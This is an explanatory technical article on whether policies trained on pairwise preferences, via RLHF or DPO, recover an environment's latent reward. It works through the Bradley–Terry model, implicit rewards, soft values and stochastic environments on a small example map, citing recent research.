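# Can a policy trained only on pairwise preferences recover the reward of its environment?

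## What would it mean to recover a reward without acting in the environment?

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a series of decisions that earn a high total score. The program usually learns by acting, observing the result and its score, and adjusting its behaviour. This requires someone to write a scoring rule, but for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg, where the rule would have to turn sensor readings into a score. The program also has to act while it is still bad at the task, which can be expensive or dangerous in fields such as robotics, health care and driving, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020).

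Comparisons offer a way around both. Someone records a set of attempts, a judge compares them two at a time and marks the better one, and the program trains only on those marks. It never receives a score, and it doesn't act in the environment during training. Whether it recovers the scoring rule behind the marks depends a good deal on what "recover" means.

### One map, three routes

A small map can illustrate the basic terms. A walker can go from the start straight through mud to the goal, or take a detour to a junction. From the junction, one path leads to the goal and the other into a pit. Each place is a *state*, and each choice is an *action*. A *trajectory* is the ordered sequence of states and actions in a complete walk. The *environment* is the map together with the rule for what follows each action. On this map the rule involves no chance, so the detour always leads to the junction.

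Every step carries a number, the *reward*: −1 for stepping into the mud, +2 for reaching the goal, 0 for anything else. The sum of the rewards along one trajectory is its *return*. (The general definition also shrinks later rewards by a discount factor. With two steps to a walk it can stay out.)

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reference policy* is the policy before preference training. Here, it gives each of the two actions a probability of 1/2, both at the start and at the junction.

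| Route | Rewards | Return | Probability under the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mud, then goal | −1, +2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Detour, then goal | 0, +2 | 2 | 1/4 |
| Detour, then pit | 0, 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The reference policy's average return is therefore ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 0 = 1. Its two options at the start are worth the same, because a walker who takes the detour and tosses a coin at the junction gets 2 half the time and 0 the other half, which averages 1. The detour is better only for a walker who then avoids the pit.

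### Comparisons and the reward behind them

A learner that trains on comparisons sees the routes but not the rewards or returns. The reward is *latent*, meaning that it determines which behaviour the judge prefers but is hidden from the learner. Christiano and colleagues say that a reward function "generates" a set of preferences if the judge prefers one stretch of behaviour to another whenever the first has the higher total reward. Such a judge would always rank the detour to the goal above the mud, and the mud above the pit.

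Real judges waver, and they waver more when the options are close. The usual way to describe this is the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 in which the chance of preferring A to B depends on the difference between their returns, G(A) and G(B):

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(A) - G(B))}}$$

When two paths have equal returns, a judge picks either one with probability 0.5. When the returns differ by 1, the judge picks the better path with probability 0.73. This applies to the detour to the goal over the mud, and to the mud over the pit. The detour and the pit differ by 2, so the judge picks the detour with probability 0.88. Christiano and colleagues note that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

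*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that a judge perceives each option's value plus a random error. The formula follows if the errors are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve. When two options differ in value by 10, the formula predicts about one mistake in 22,000 comparisons, but people press the wrong button at some steady rate however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues accounted for this by assuming that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted agreement at 95%.

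The formula depends only on the difference between the two returns. Adding 5 to the return of every route changes none of the probabilities, so the zero point of the scale is one of several things that comparisons cannot determine.

A latent reward may also not exist at all. In an experiment it can exist by construction, because the researcher writes a reward and hides it from the learner. Christiano and colleagues ran some of their tests this way, with a program that answered each query by looking up which clip had earned more reward. With human judges, the latent reward is an assumption. If a group of people on balance prefers mud to detour, detour to pit and pit to mud, no set of returns fits their preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that fitting still produces the Bradley–Terry model closest to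 the judges' actual preference frequencies, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. A learner can therefore fit a reward to comparisons that no reward produced, and the fitting procedure alone will not detect this.

### Two ways to train on comparisons

The older approach is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. It first fits a *reward model*, a network that scores behaviour, so that the scores predict the judges' choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. It then trains a policy to earn a high score from that model. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, both stages ran at the same time. The policy played Atari games or moved a simulated robot, judges compared clips one or two seconds long, and the reward model kept adjusting to their answers. The judges saw less than 1% of what the policy did, but the policy acted in the environment throughout.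 With language models, the stages usually come one after the other, and the second includes a penalty, weighted by a number called β, for drifting away from the reference policy.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name, or DPO, for language models. DPO drops the separate reward model and the second stage. It takes a fixed set of pairs and adjusts the policy so that, measured against the reference policy, the preferred behaviour in each pair gains probability relative to the other. Its *implicit reward* for a behaviour is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained policy's probability for that behaviour and the reference policy's. DPO puts this in place of the return in the Bradley–Terry formula, which a short derivation justifies. The method is now widely used, and Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment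 Algorithms* lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it. Lambert thinks that DPO is at its core fitting a reward model, and that people often miss this because it appears only to train a policy.

### What "no interaction" allows and forbids

A policy can learn from a preference dataset without acting in the environment because a person or an earlier policy has already acted there to produce the trajectories. Levine and colleagues define offline learning as training a new policy on a fixed dataset that some policy, perhaps an unknown one, collected once. The new policy enters the environment only after training. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this to comparisons. Its learner gets a fixed set of trajectories without rewards, plus pairwise labels on some segments of them, and no further contact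 with the environment.

The rule forbids taking an action during training, in the environment or in a simulator of it, and observing what follows. A walker in training may not try the second path at the junction to find out where it goes. But the learner may compute what its policy would do at the junction, or even draw an action at random from the policy, provided that nobody carries the action out. Once training is over, the researcher puts the finished policy on the map and measures its return. That is interaction too, but it comes too late to teach the policy anything. (If the researcher trains twenty policies and keeps whichever scored best on the map, interaction has crept back in.)

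The distinction between acting in an environment and not acting in it is a little less clear for language models. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action, and the environment only appends that token to the text. The result of every action can therefore be determined in advance. RLHF for a chatbot samples answers constantly, but the only information it gets from outside the text is a score from the reward model. DPO needs no new samples, so Zeng and colleagues classify it as learning "without online generations". When an agent clicks on a web page, by contrast, the model can't determine the next page by appending tokens.

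A method can use a reward model without interacting with the environment, or interact without using a reward model. Yang and colleagues describe a common offline recipe that fits a reward model to the comparisons, uses it to label every recorded step with a reward, and runs an offline learning algorithm on the result. Lambert describes online versions of DPO, which have no reward model but do involve interaction, because the model produces new responses and receives new preferences on them during training.

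A learner with a reward model and a known map has yet another option, which is to plan. The method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the end. Write Q(s, a) for the best total still obtainable after action a in state s. Where chance plays no part,

$$Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where s′ is the state that a leads to. At the junction the goal is worth 2 and the pit 0, so being at the junction is worth 2. At the start the detour is then worth 0 + 2 = 2 and the mud −1 + 2 = 1. The planner chooses the detour without having taken a step. Good behaviour after training without interaction is therefore no special mark of DPO. What sets DPO apart is that nobody hands it the map or a separate reward model. On a map this small even that difference is thin, since recordings of the three routes contain everything there is to know about the layout.

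### Four things "recover" can mean

The claim that a policy trained on comparisons from the map has recovered the reward could mean at least four different things.

In the weakest sense, recovering a reward means that the learner can *rank new trajectories correctly*. Pukdee and colleagues make this the goal of preference learning, where the learner must predict which trajectory the judge would prefer in a pair that was not in the data. If the training pairs compare the detour to the goal with the mud, and the mud with the pit, a fair test is to compare the detour with the pit. The two reward gaps of 1 add up to 2, so a learner that has understood the comparisons should give a probability of 0.88 that the judge prefers the detour. The same test works for a DPO policy, with its implicit rewards in place of a reward model's scores.

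A second claim is that the policy *behaves well under the latent reward*. Testing this requires running the policy on the map and scoring it with the true rewards. Christiano and colleagues ask that the policy earn nearly as much as one trained directly on the true reward. Here the reference policy averages 1, the best possible policy gets 2, and a policy that β holds close to the reference will score somewhere in between. A policy can behave well without the learner knowing the exact rewards, since taking the detour and then the goal would still be the best plan if the goal gave +10 or the mud carried a penalty of 50. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) therefore notes that pinning down a unique reward is often unnecessary, because it does not matter which reward the learner finds if all the rewards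 that fit the data lead to the same behaviour.

Someone who wants to inspect or reuse the reward needs training to yield the reward function itself, which here is −1 for the mud and +2 for the goal. Comparisons of whole routes give only indirect evidence about these values. A reward of 0 for the mud and +1 for the step from there to the goal gives the same return as the true rewards, so someone judging only complete routes couldn't tell them apart. Fitted rewards can also be clearly wrong. Yang and colleagues experimented on a simulated walking robot that had to run or do flips, using a pretrained system that turns any reward function into a policy without further training. They gave the system either the true reward or one fitted to comparisons. The fitted rewards clustered in the middle of the range, and the resulting policies earned substantially lower returns.

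The last and most demanding claim is that the learner can *act well when the map changes*. Suppose a rockfall closes the path from the junction to the goal. A policy that has learned to take the detour still takes it, finds only the pit ahead, and gets 0. Someone with the true step rewards and the new map would plan again, go through the mud and get 1. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) reports nearly the same experiment, but with a learner that worked from expert demonstrations rather than comparisons. In a small maze, a wall was moved between training and testing, and a policy trained to imitate the expert headed down its old path, now blocked. In a second task, a simulated four-legged "ant" was trained to run, and then its two front legs were shrunk and disabled. The imitating policy failed to move forward and scored −58.8.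 A new policy, trained on a reward the learner had extracted from the demonstrations, crawled forward on the hind legs and scored 130.3, against 315.5 for training on the true reward.

Fu and colleagues' maze runs succeeded consistently only when the learned reward depended solely on the agent's position. When the reward could also depend on the action, it was higher for moves that had worked in the old maze, and a policy trained on it took the same blocked route as the imitator.

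## How can a policy contain a reward it was never shown?

DPO works because, under the objective that RLHF uses, the best policy (a set of probabilities) and the reward (a set of scores) determine each other almost completely. This is easiest to see when each complete route on the map counts as one choice. The walker picks one of the three routes at the start and follows it to the end, so the rewards of single steps don't matter yet.

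### From a reward to the best policy

RLHF scores a policy by its average return minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,G(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here y ranges over the routes, G(y) is the return of route y, and π(y) and π_ref(y) are its probabilities under the trained and reference policies. The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

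With β = 1, the reference policy on the map scores 1, because it gets an average reward of 1 and incurs no penalty. A policy that always takes the detour to the goal gets a reward of 2, but its divergence is log 4, or 1.386, so it scores 0.614. The best policy lies between these two.

Rafailov and colleagues find it with a formula that is older than DPO. Multiply each route's reference probability by e^(G/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

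$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{G(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{G(y)/\beta}$$

Rewriting the objective in terms of π* shows that no other policy scores as high. The score of any policy π equals β log Z, which is the same for every policy, minus β times the divergence of π from π*. That divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise.

For the map with β = 1, Z is 3.456:

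| Route | Return G | Reference probability | Reference × e^G | Best policy π* | log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mud, then goal | 1 | 0.500 | 1.359 | 0.393 | −0.240 |
| Detour, then goal | 2 | 0.250 | 1.847 | 0.534 | 0.760 |
| Detour, then pit | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.072 | −1.240 |

This policy earns 1.462 on average and scores 1.240 after the penalty, which is log Z, as it should be.

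We can work out Z by hand for three routes, but for a language model the sum runs over every answer y the model could write, which is too many to add up. RLHF therefore approaches π* by trial and error.

### Running the formula backwards

DPO reads the same formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the return in terms of the policy:

$$G(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

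The first term is the implicit reward, which the last column of the table lists for the map. Each entry is the true return minus 1.240, so the detour to the goal is 1 above the mud and 2 above the pit, the same differences as in the hidden returns.

The constant β log Z is still unknown in a realistic problem, but it is the same for every route, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. If σ stands for the logistic function in that formula, then

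$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)$$

The right-hand side contains nothing but probabilities of two particular behaviours, and a computer can calculate those directly. The last step is to put the policy in training, π_θ, in place of the unknown π* and adjust it until it makes the judges' recorded choices as likely as possible. Writing w for the preferred behaviour in a pair and l for the other, this means minimising

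$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(w,\,l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right)\right]$$

That is the whole DPO loss. For a language model, the probabilities are conditional on a prompt, and each prompt has its own Z. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) orders the alternative methods by how much information about the reward they need. A method that fits the log ratio to the reward itself needs both the rewards and Z. One that fits differences in reward doesn't need Z, but still needs the differences to be measured. A method that fits choices needs neither Z nor any measurement of the reward.

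### What training does to a pair

Each training step raises the log probability of the preferred behaviour and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is weighted by the probability, under the policy's current implicit rewards, that the rejected behaviour is the better one. At the start the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has weight 0.5. Once the implicit rewards order a pair correctly by a wide margin, that pair has little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a cruder method without this weighting, which raised one probability and lowered the other without limit. On summarisation it produced nonsense, including one summary that repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

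The weights also explain how training can stop at the right difference. Suppose 1,000 judges choose between the detour to the goal and the mud. By the Bradley–Terry formula, about 731 choose the detour and 269 choose the mud. Once the implicit rewards differ by 1, each of the 731 labels pushes the difference up with weight 0.269, and each of the 269 pushes it down with weight 0.731. The two totals are equal, so the difference stays at 1. The share of mistaken choices therefore determines the difference the policy learns. If every judge chose the detour, no label would push the difference down, and the loss would keep falling as the difference grew towards infinity.

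The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers in a pair. Lambert points out that in practice the probabilities of both answers often fall, with the rejected one falling faster, and the lost probability has to go to behaviours that neither answer represents.

β has more than one job here. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, notes that the slope of the loss with respect to the log-ratio gap is exactly −β/2 at the start, so a small β also makes for small steps. A small β is supposed to let the policy move further from the reference. But when Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at a fixed learning rate, the policy ended up further away with β = 0.002 than with β = 0.01, and with β = 0.0005 it barely moved. (This was with plain gradient descent; the adaptive optimizers that most people use partly hide the effect.) β also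 absorbs the judges' noise. If judges are twice as erratic as the standard formula assumes, DPO needs half the β to reach the same policy.

### Every reward has a policy to match

Rafailov and colleagues showed that this trick works for any reward. They put two rewards in the same class if they differ only by a constant for each prompt, as (1, 2, 0) and (6, 7, 5) do for the three routes. Rewards in the same class produce the same preference probabilities and the same best policy. The researchers proved that every class contains exactly one reward of the form β log(π/π_ref), provided that β is positive and the reference policy gives every behaviour some probability. In the map's class, that reward is (−0.240, 0.760, −1.240).

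Each class of rewards contains exactly one implicit reward. The closed formula gives the best policy for any reward, and subtracting β log Z from the reward leaves that policy's implicit reward, which is in the same class as the original. The class can't contain a second implicit reward, because adding a nonzero constant to the first would multiply all the policy's probabilities by the same factor, and they would no longer sum to 1.

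The theorem that every reward has a matching policy assumes the policy can take on any probabilities, which a neural network of fixed size may not be able to do. Every policy, even one trained on random labels, also has a matching implicit reward. For the untrained reference policy, that reward is zero everywhere. So having an implicit reward doesn't show that a policy has learned the right one. The derivation gives a reason to expect that only when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and training reaches the minimum of the loss.

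The 2023 experiments mainly tested DPO's usefulness rather than this kind of recovery. With language models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed RLHF at making film reviews positive, summarising Reddit posts and answering single questions.

### The right reward and the wrong route

Setting β to 2 doubles the penalty for leaving the reference policy. The best policy then takes the mud with probability 0.470, the detour to the goal with 0.387 and the detour to the pit with 0.143. Its implicit rewards are −0.124, 0.876 and −1.124. These are again the true returns minus a constant, now 1.124, so every difference in return is still exactly right. However, the policy takes the mud more often than the detour to the goal, even though the detour has the higher return.

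Training has worked correctly. The reference policy takes the mud twice as often as the detour to the goal. A return gap of 1 multiplies the detour's relative probability by e^(1/β), which is 2.718 when β = 1 and 1.649 when β = 2. The detour becomes more likely than the mud only if this factor exceeds 2, which requires β below 1.443. The walker's behaviour depends on the policy's final probabilities, whereas the implicit reward measures how far they have moved from the reference.

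We can therefore score a policy's ranking of a pair in two ways. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *reward accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the preferred behaviour has the higher implicit reward, from *ranking accuracy*, the share in which it has the higher probability. At β = 2, the map policy's reward accuracy is three out of three and its ranking accuracy is two out of three. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, since people sample from the policy and not from the log ratio.

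They also worked out what perfect training would give. If a proportion α of judges prefers w, the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(w)}{\pi^*(l)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For the detour against the mud at β = 2, the formula gives ½ × (0.731/0.269)^½ = 0.824, which matches 0.387/0.470. It holds for both DPO and RLHF, whether or not the result is above 1.

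Real models fall well short of it. On a set of instruction-following comparisons, four publicly available models trained with DPO or RLHF gave the preferred answer the higher probability only 40–42% of the time. This is partly because longer answers have lower probabilities, but correcting for length raised the figure only to 53–54%. Perfect training would have reached 93–99% at the middle of the range of β that Chen and colleagues considered. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO. When it did best on held-out data, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference model's wrong rankings. The loss fell mostly because training widened gaps that were already in the right direction.

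### When are DPO and RLHF equivalent?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, build a stronger claim on this gap between reward and behaviour. They argue that the two methods pursue the same goal only if the best policy under RLHF itself gives the preferred behaviour the higher probability. For every pair in the data, this requires

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)} > -\frac{G(w) - G(l)}{\beta}$$

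The left side measures how strongly the reference policy already favours the preferred behaviour, and the right side measures how large a disadvantage the reward can overcome. For the detour against the mud, the left side is −0.693. The condition holds when β = 1, because the right side is −1, but fails when β = 2, because the right side is −0.5.

When it fails, according to Yang, Zhang and colleagues, RLHF converges to its compromise between reward and closeness to the reference, while DPO instead optimizes improvement over the reference policy. They prove that there is then a region of policies that improve on the reference but still choose the worse behaviour more often. On the map, these are the policies that take the detour to the goal less often than the mud, but more than half as often. DPO's loss falls as a policy moves through this region, so the problem doesn't show up in the loss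 curve, and the training signal weakens as the policy gets closer to leaving the region.

The region exists, but the claim that the two methods give different policies exactly when the condition fails does not hold. To show that RLHF's best policy is not DPO's, the proof shifts a little probability from the rejected behaviour to the preferred one and finds that the loss falls. But it counts only labels that favour the better behaviour. Under the Bradley–Terry model, some labels favour the other one, and at the optimum they cancel the gain exactly, as the 269 judges do on the map. Without those labels, the same shift also lowers the loss when the condition holds. The map at β = 2 is a counterexample, because the condition fails there and DPO trained on enough Bradley–Terry labels still reaches the same policy as RLHF (0.470, 0.387 and 0.143). Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix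 that the substitution behind DPO is valid whether or not the condition holds.

The narrower result is still useful because the condition identifies when the optimum that both methods share ranks a pair wrongly. One-sided labels are also common, since most preference datasets record one verdict per pair. With such labels, DPO has no finite optimum for an isolated pair, whereas RLHF with a fixed reward does. When the condition also fails, the two methods make different behaviours more likely.

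How often that happens depends largely on the size of the reward gaps. Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured failures in 45.5% of pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1. The right side of the condition, ignoring the minus sign, averaged only 0.20, which implies an average reward gap of 0.02. At that gap, a Bradley–Terry judge would pick the better answer 50.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues took their gaps from how human raters' votes split. The raters often agreed, and the study found few failures at typical values of β. The two studies used different models and data, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But the reference model's log ratios in the Llama measurement had a standard deviation of 46.7, and even a reward gap of 2 would offset a log ratio of only 20, so failures are probably common for long answers.

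The proposed remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a bonus to the RLHF objective for favouring the preferred behaviour in each pair. In the resulting loss, the difference in implicit reward has to clear an extra margin:

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right)$$

The number γ sets the strength of the bonus. The margin is largest for behaviours that the reference policy rarely produces. Yang, Zhang and colleagues prove that a large enough γ makes the best policy favour the preferred behaviour in every pair. By their formula, any γ above 0.064 would be large enough for the map at β = 2.

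In their main experiment, also with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO did slightly better than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against a baseline. After adjustment for length, CPO won 26.6% of comparisons and DPO won 25.1%. On the harder questions of Arena-Hard, CPO won 32.6% and DPO won 28.9%. The difference was much larger when they first spoiled the reference model by training it on rejected answers. DPO then won 15–17% and CPO 24–28%, and many pairs stayed in the bad region under DPO but left it under CPO. This fits the theory, though DPO did no worse with the most spoiled reference than with the middle one. A further test makes the explanation less certain. If the problem were simply that the reference policy favours the wrong answer, treating it as neutral on those pairs should help. A version of DPO that did this won 23.9%, while CPO won 34.0% under the same judge,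 so much of CPO's advantage may have another cause.

All of these tests measure behaviour, and on the map at β = 2, better behaviour makes the implicit rewards less accurate. For a policy to take the detour to the goal at least as often as the mud, the implicit rewards of the two routes must differ by at least 2 log 2, or about 1.386, but the true difference is 1. To read the returns from a policy trained with CPO, one would have to subtract the margin first.

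## What does the policy learn when the task takes many steps?

So far each route has counted as a single choice. A walker on the map really chooses twice, at the start and again at the junction, and the trained policy holds a probability for every action in every place. The probability of a route is the product of the probabilities of its actions, so its implicit reward is a sum with one term per step:

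$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Rafailov and colleagues show in *From r to Q* that each term is an *advantage*, not the reward for that step. An action's advantage is the value of taking it, counting everything that can still follow, minus the value of the state before the walker acted.

### What a place is worth

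A planner who works backwards from the end can assume that the walker always takes the best action. A policy held to its reference doesn't, so the maximum in the planner's equation gives way to something softer:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

V(s) is the *soft value* of a state, the most that any policy can expect from there once it has paid the penalty for leaving the reference. It is zero when the walk is over. The equation for Q is the *soft Bellman equation*. (Rafailov and colleagues put the logarithm of the reference probability inside Q. Keeping it outside makes the numbers easier to follow and changes no result.)

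With β = 1, the two options at the junction have Q-values of 2 for the goal and 0 for the pit. The junction is therefore worth log(½e² + ½) = 1.434, which is between the average of 1 from choosing at random and the 2 from always choosing the goal. At the start, the mud has a Q-value of −1 + 2 = 1 and the detour has 0 + 1.434 = 1.434, so the start is worth 1.240. This is the same log Z as when each of the three routes was a single choice.

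The best policy follows from these values one state at a time:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}$$

It takes the detour with probability 0.607 and then the goal with probability 0.881. The product is 0.534, the same as before.

### Why the step scores are not rewards

Taking logarithms of that formula and substituting the soft Bellman equation gives the score of a single step:

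$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

| Step | True reward | Score (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Start to mud | −1 | −0.240 |
| Start to junction | 0 | +0.194 |
| Mud to goal | +2 | 0 |
| Junction to goal | +2 | +0.566 |
| Junction to pit | 0 | −1.434 |

Stepping onto the detour gives no reward, but it scores +0.194 because the junction has a higher value than the start. Stepping from the mud to the goal gives a reward of +2 but scores 0 because the walker has no other move. Reaching the goal from the junction, where the walker could have chosen the pit instead, scores +0.566.

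Along a route the values cancel. Each step adds the value of the place it reaches, and the next step subtracts it again. What remains is

$$\sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = G(y) - V(s_0)$$

where s₀ is the start. The detour to the goal scores 0.194 + 0.566 = 0.760, the mud −0.240 + 0 = −0.240, and the detour to the pit 0.194 − 1.434 = −1.240. These are the implicit rewards of the whole routes again, with the differences in return intact. Two routes from the same start share V(s₀), so it cancels just as β log Z did.

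The judges compared only whole routes, but the policy ends up with a score for every step. The split between steps is determined because the policy's action probabilities must add up to 1 at the start and again at the junction, and only one set of probabilities gives the three routes their correct shares. The true rewards don't have to meet this constraint, which is why the scores differ from them. The values V move reward from one step to another without changing the differences between routes, which is called reward shaping.

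Advantages are convenient for acting because they already include what lies ahead, whereas a walker with true step rewards has to look ahead to see why the detour is worth taking. But V depends on the map. If a rockfall closed the path from the junction to the goal, the old score of +0.194 for the detour would be wrong, though the true reward would still be 0.

### How much the step scores show

Every policy, however it was trained, has a matching implicit reward, and its step scores are advantages for some reward. For example, if we take the log ratios themselves as the rewards, every soft value is zero and the policy is already optimal. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, extend this reading to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates demonstrations without comparisons. They identify the model's raw output scores with Q-values, up to an unknown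 constant in each state. To compare the values of two states, they have to assume that this constant varies less than the values do.

Rafailov and colleagues looked for signs that the step scores match the judges' preferences in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a $38,000 job offer for an entry-level position, changed it to mention $250,000 and a management position, and calculated the log ratio of every token. The altered tokens scored low and the rest changed little, although the training labels recorded only which whole summary was better. This is encouraging, but it is a qualitative illustration, not a measurement across many errors.

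Rafailov and colleagues also tested a consequence of the theory. For a partly finished answer, the penalised reward so far plus the soft value of the point reached equals a constant plus β times the log probability of the text. Searching for the most probable text should therefore amount to planning with the policy's implicit reward. When the search kept five candidate continuations at each step, GPT-4 chose its summaries over the dataset's preferred ones 10–15% more often. Keeping more than five made the answers much longer and lowered the win rate. They take this as a sign that the search over-optimised a learned reward that is only approximately right.

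Reading the log ratio as an advantage also helps explain why DPO often lowers the probability of preferred answers. The log ratio is never positive when averaged over the reference policy's own actions. At the junction, the average is ½ × 0.566 − ½ × 1.434 = −0.434. Developers commonly first fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred answers, so those answers resemble its own output. Their average log ratio then has to fall as the trained policy moves away from the reference policy.

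### What the derivation assumes

The argument requires both trajectories in a pair to start in the same state, so that V(s₀) cancels, and to run to the end, where V is zero. The judges' preferences must also follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to returns, and taking a given action in a given state must always lead to the same next state.

Short clips violate the requirement that a trajectory run to its end. Suppose a judge sees only the first step of two walks and adds up the rewards. The step towards the junction has a reward 1 higher than the step into the mud, so the judge prefers it 73% of the time. But the best policy's scores for the two steps differ by only 0.434, which corresponds to preferring the junction 61% of the time. A policy trained on these clips would step towards the junction too often, because the judge ignored the risk of the pit at the next step.

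Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO can learn the best policy under these conditions for any reward that depends on single steps. Text generation always satisfies the condition on transitions.

### Where chance breaks the argument

Suppose the junction is slippery, so a walker who gets there has no choice and is equally likely to reach the goal or fall into the pit. If two walkers take the detour and only one reaches the goal, they have still taken the same actions in the same places, so their trajectories have equal log ratios under any policy. DPO's formula therefore gives a 50% chance that the judge prefers the walker who reached the goal. The true probability is 88%, because the returns are 2 and 0.

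More training doesn't help. Any change to the policy moves both log ratios by the same amount, and the pair contributes nothing to the slope of the loss. With chance in the environment, the return of a trajectory has an extra part:

$$G(y) = V(s_0) + \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \sum_t \big[r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here Q is an average over possible outcomes, and the last sum is luck, the difference between the actual outcome and that average. The slippery junction is worth 1, so luck contributes +1 for a walker who slides to the goal and −1 for one who slides into the pit. No ratio of action probabilities can represent this luck. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) derives a similar bias term for models that solve mathematics problems over several turns and receive outside messages between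 turns. Its multi-turn version of DPO is valid only if this term is zero, which the paper justifies on the grounds that the history determines the outside message.

Luck can also make DPO favor the wrong action. Suppose the goal beyond the slippery junction is replaced by a prize worth 20 that one walker in ten reaches, while the other nine slide into the pit. The detour is then worth 2 on average against 1 for the mud, so the best policy at β = 1 takes it 73% of the time. A judge who looks at single outcomes almost always prefers the prize to the mud, but prefers the mud to the pit 73% of the time. The detour therefore wins about 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.27 = 34% of its comparisons with the mud, and a policy trained by DPO takes it 34% of the time. The comparisons show how often the detour wins, but almost nothing about how much it wins by. A separate reward model could learn different scores for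 the prize and the pit, but choosing well would still require knowing or estimating the odds of each.

### Counting visits instead of actions

Another way to handle many steps is to describe a policy by where it goes. Its *occupancy measure* d(s, a) is the share of time it spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less if there is a discount factor γ. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, restate DPO in these terms. They replace the penalty on action probabilities with a penalty on the divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, and arrive at this loss:

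$$L(d) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_t\gamma^t\left(\log\frac{d(s_t^w,a_t^w)}{d_{\text{ref}}(s_t^w,a_t^w)} - \log\frac{d(s_t^l,a_t^l)}{d_{\text{ref}}(s_t^l,a_t^l)}\right)\right)\right]$$

This loss looks like DPO with visits in place of probabilities. It covers discounted tasks that never end, but not random environments, which Nika and colleagues leave to future work. The derivation cancels the values of successive states as before, which works only if each action has one possible result. On the slippery map, visits to the goal and to the pit both change with how often the walker takes the detour, so the loss can't separate them either.

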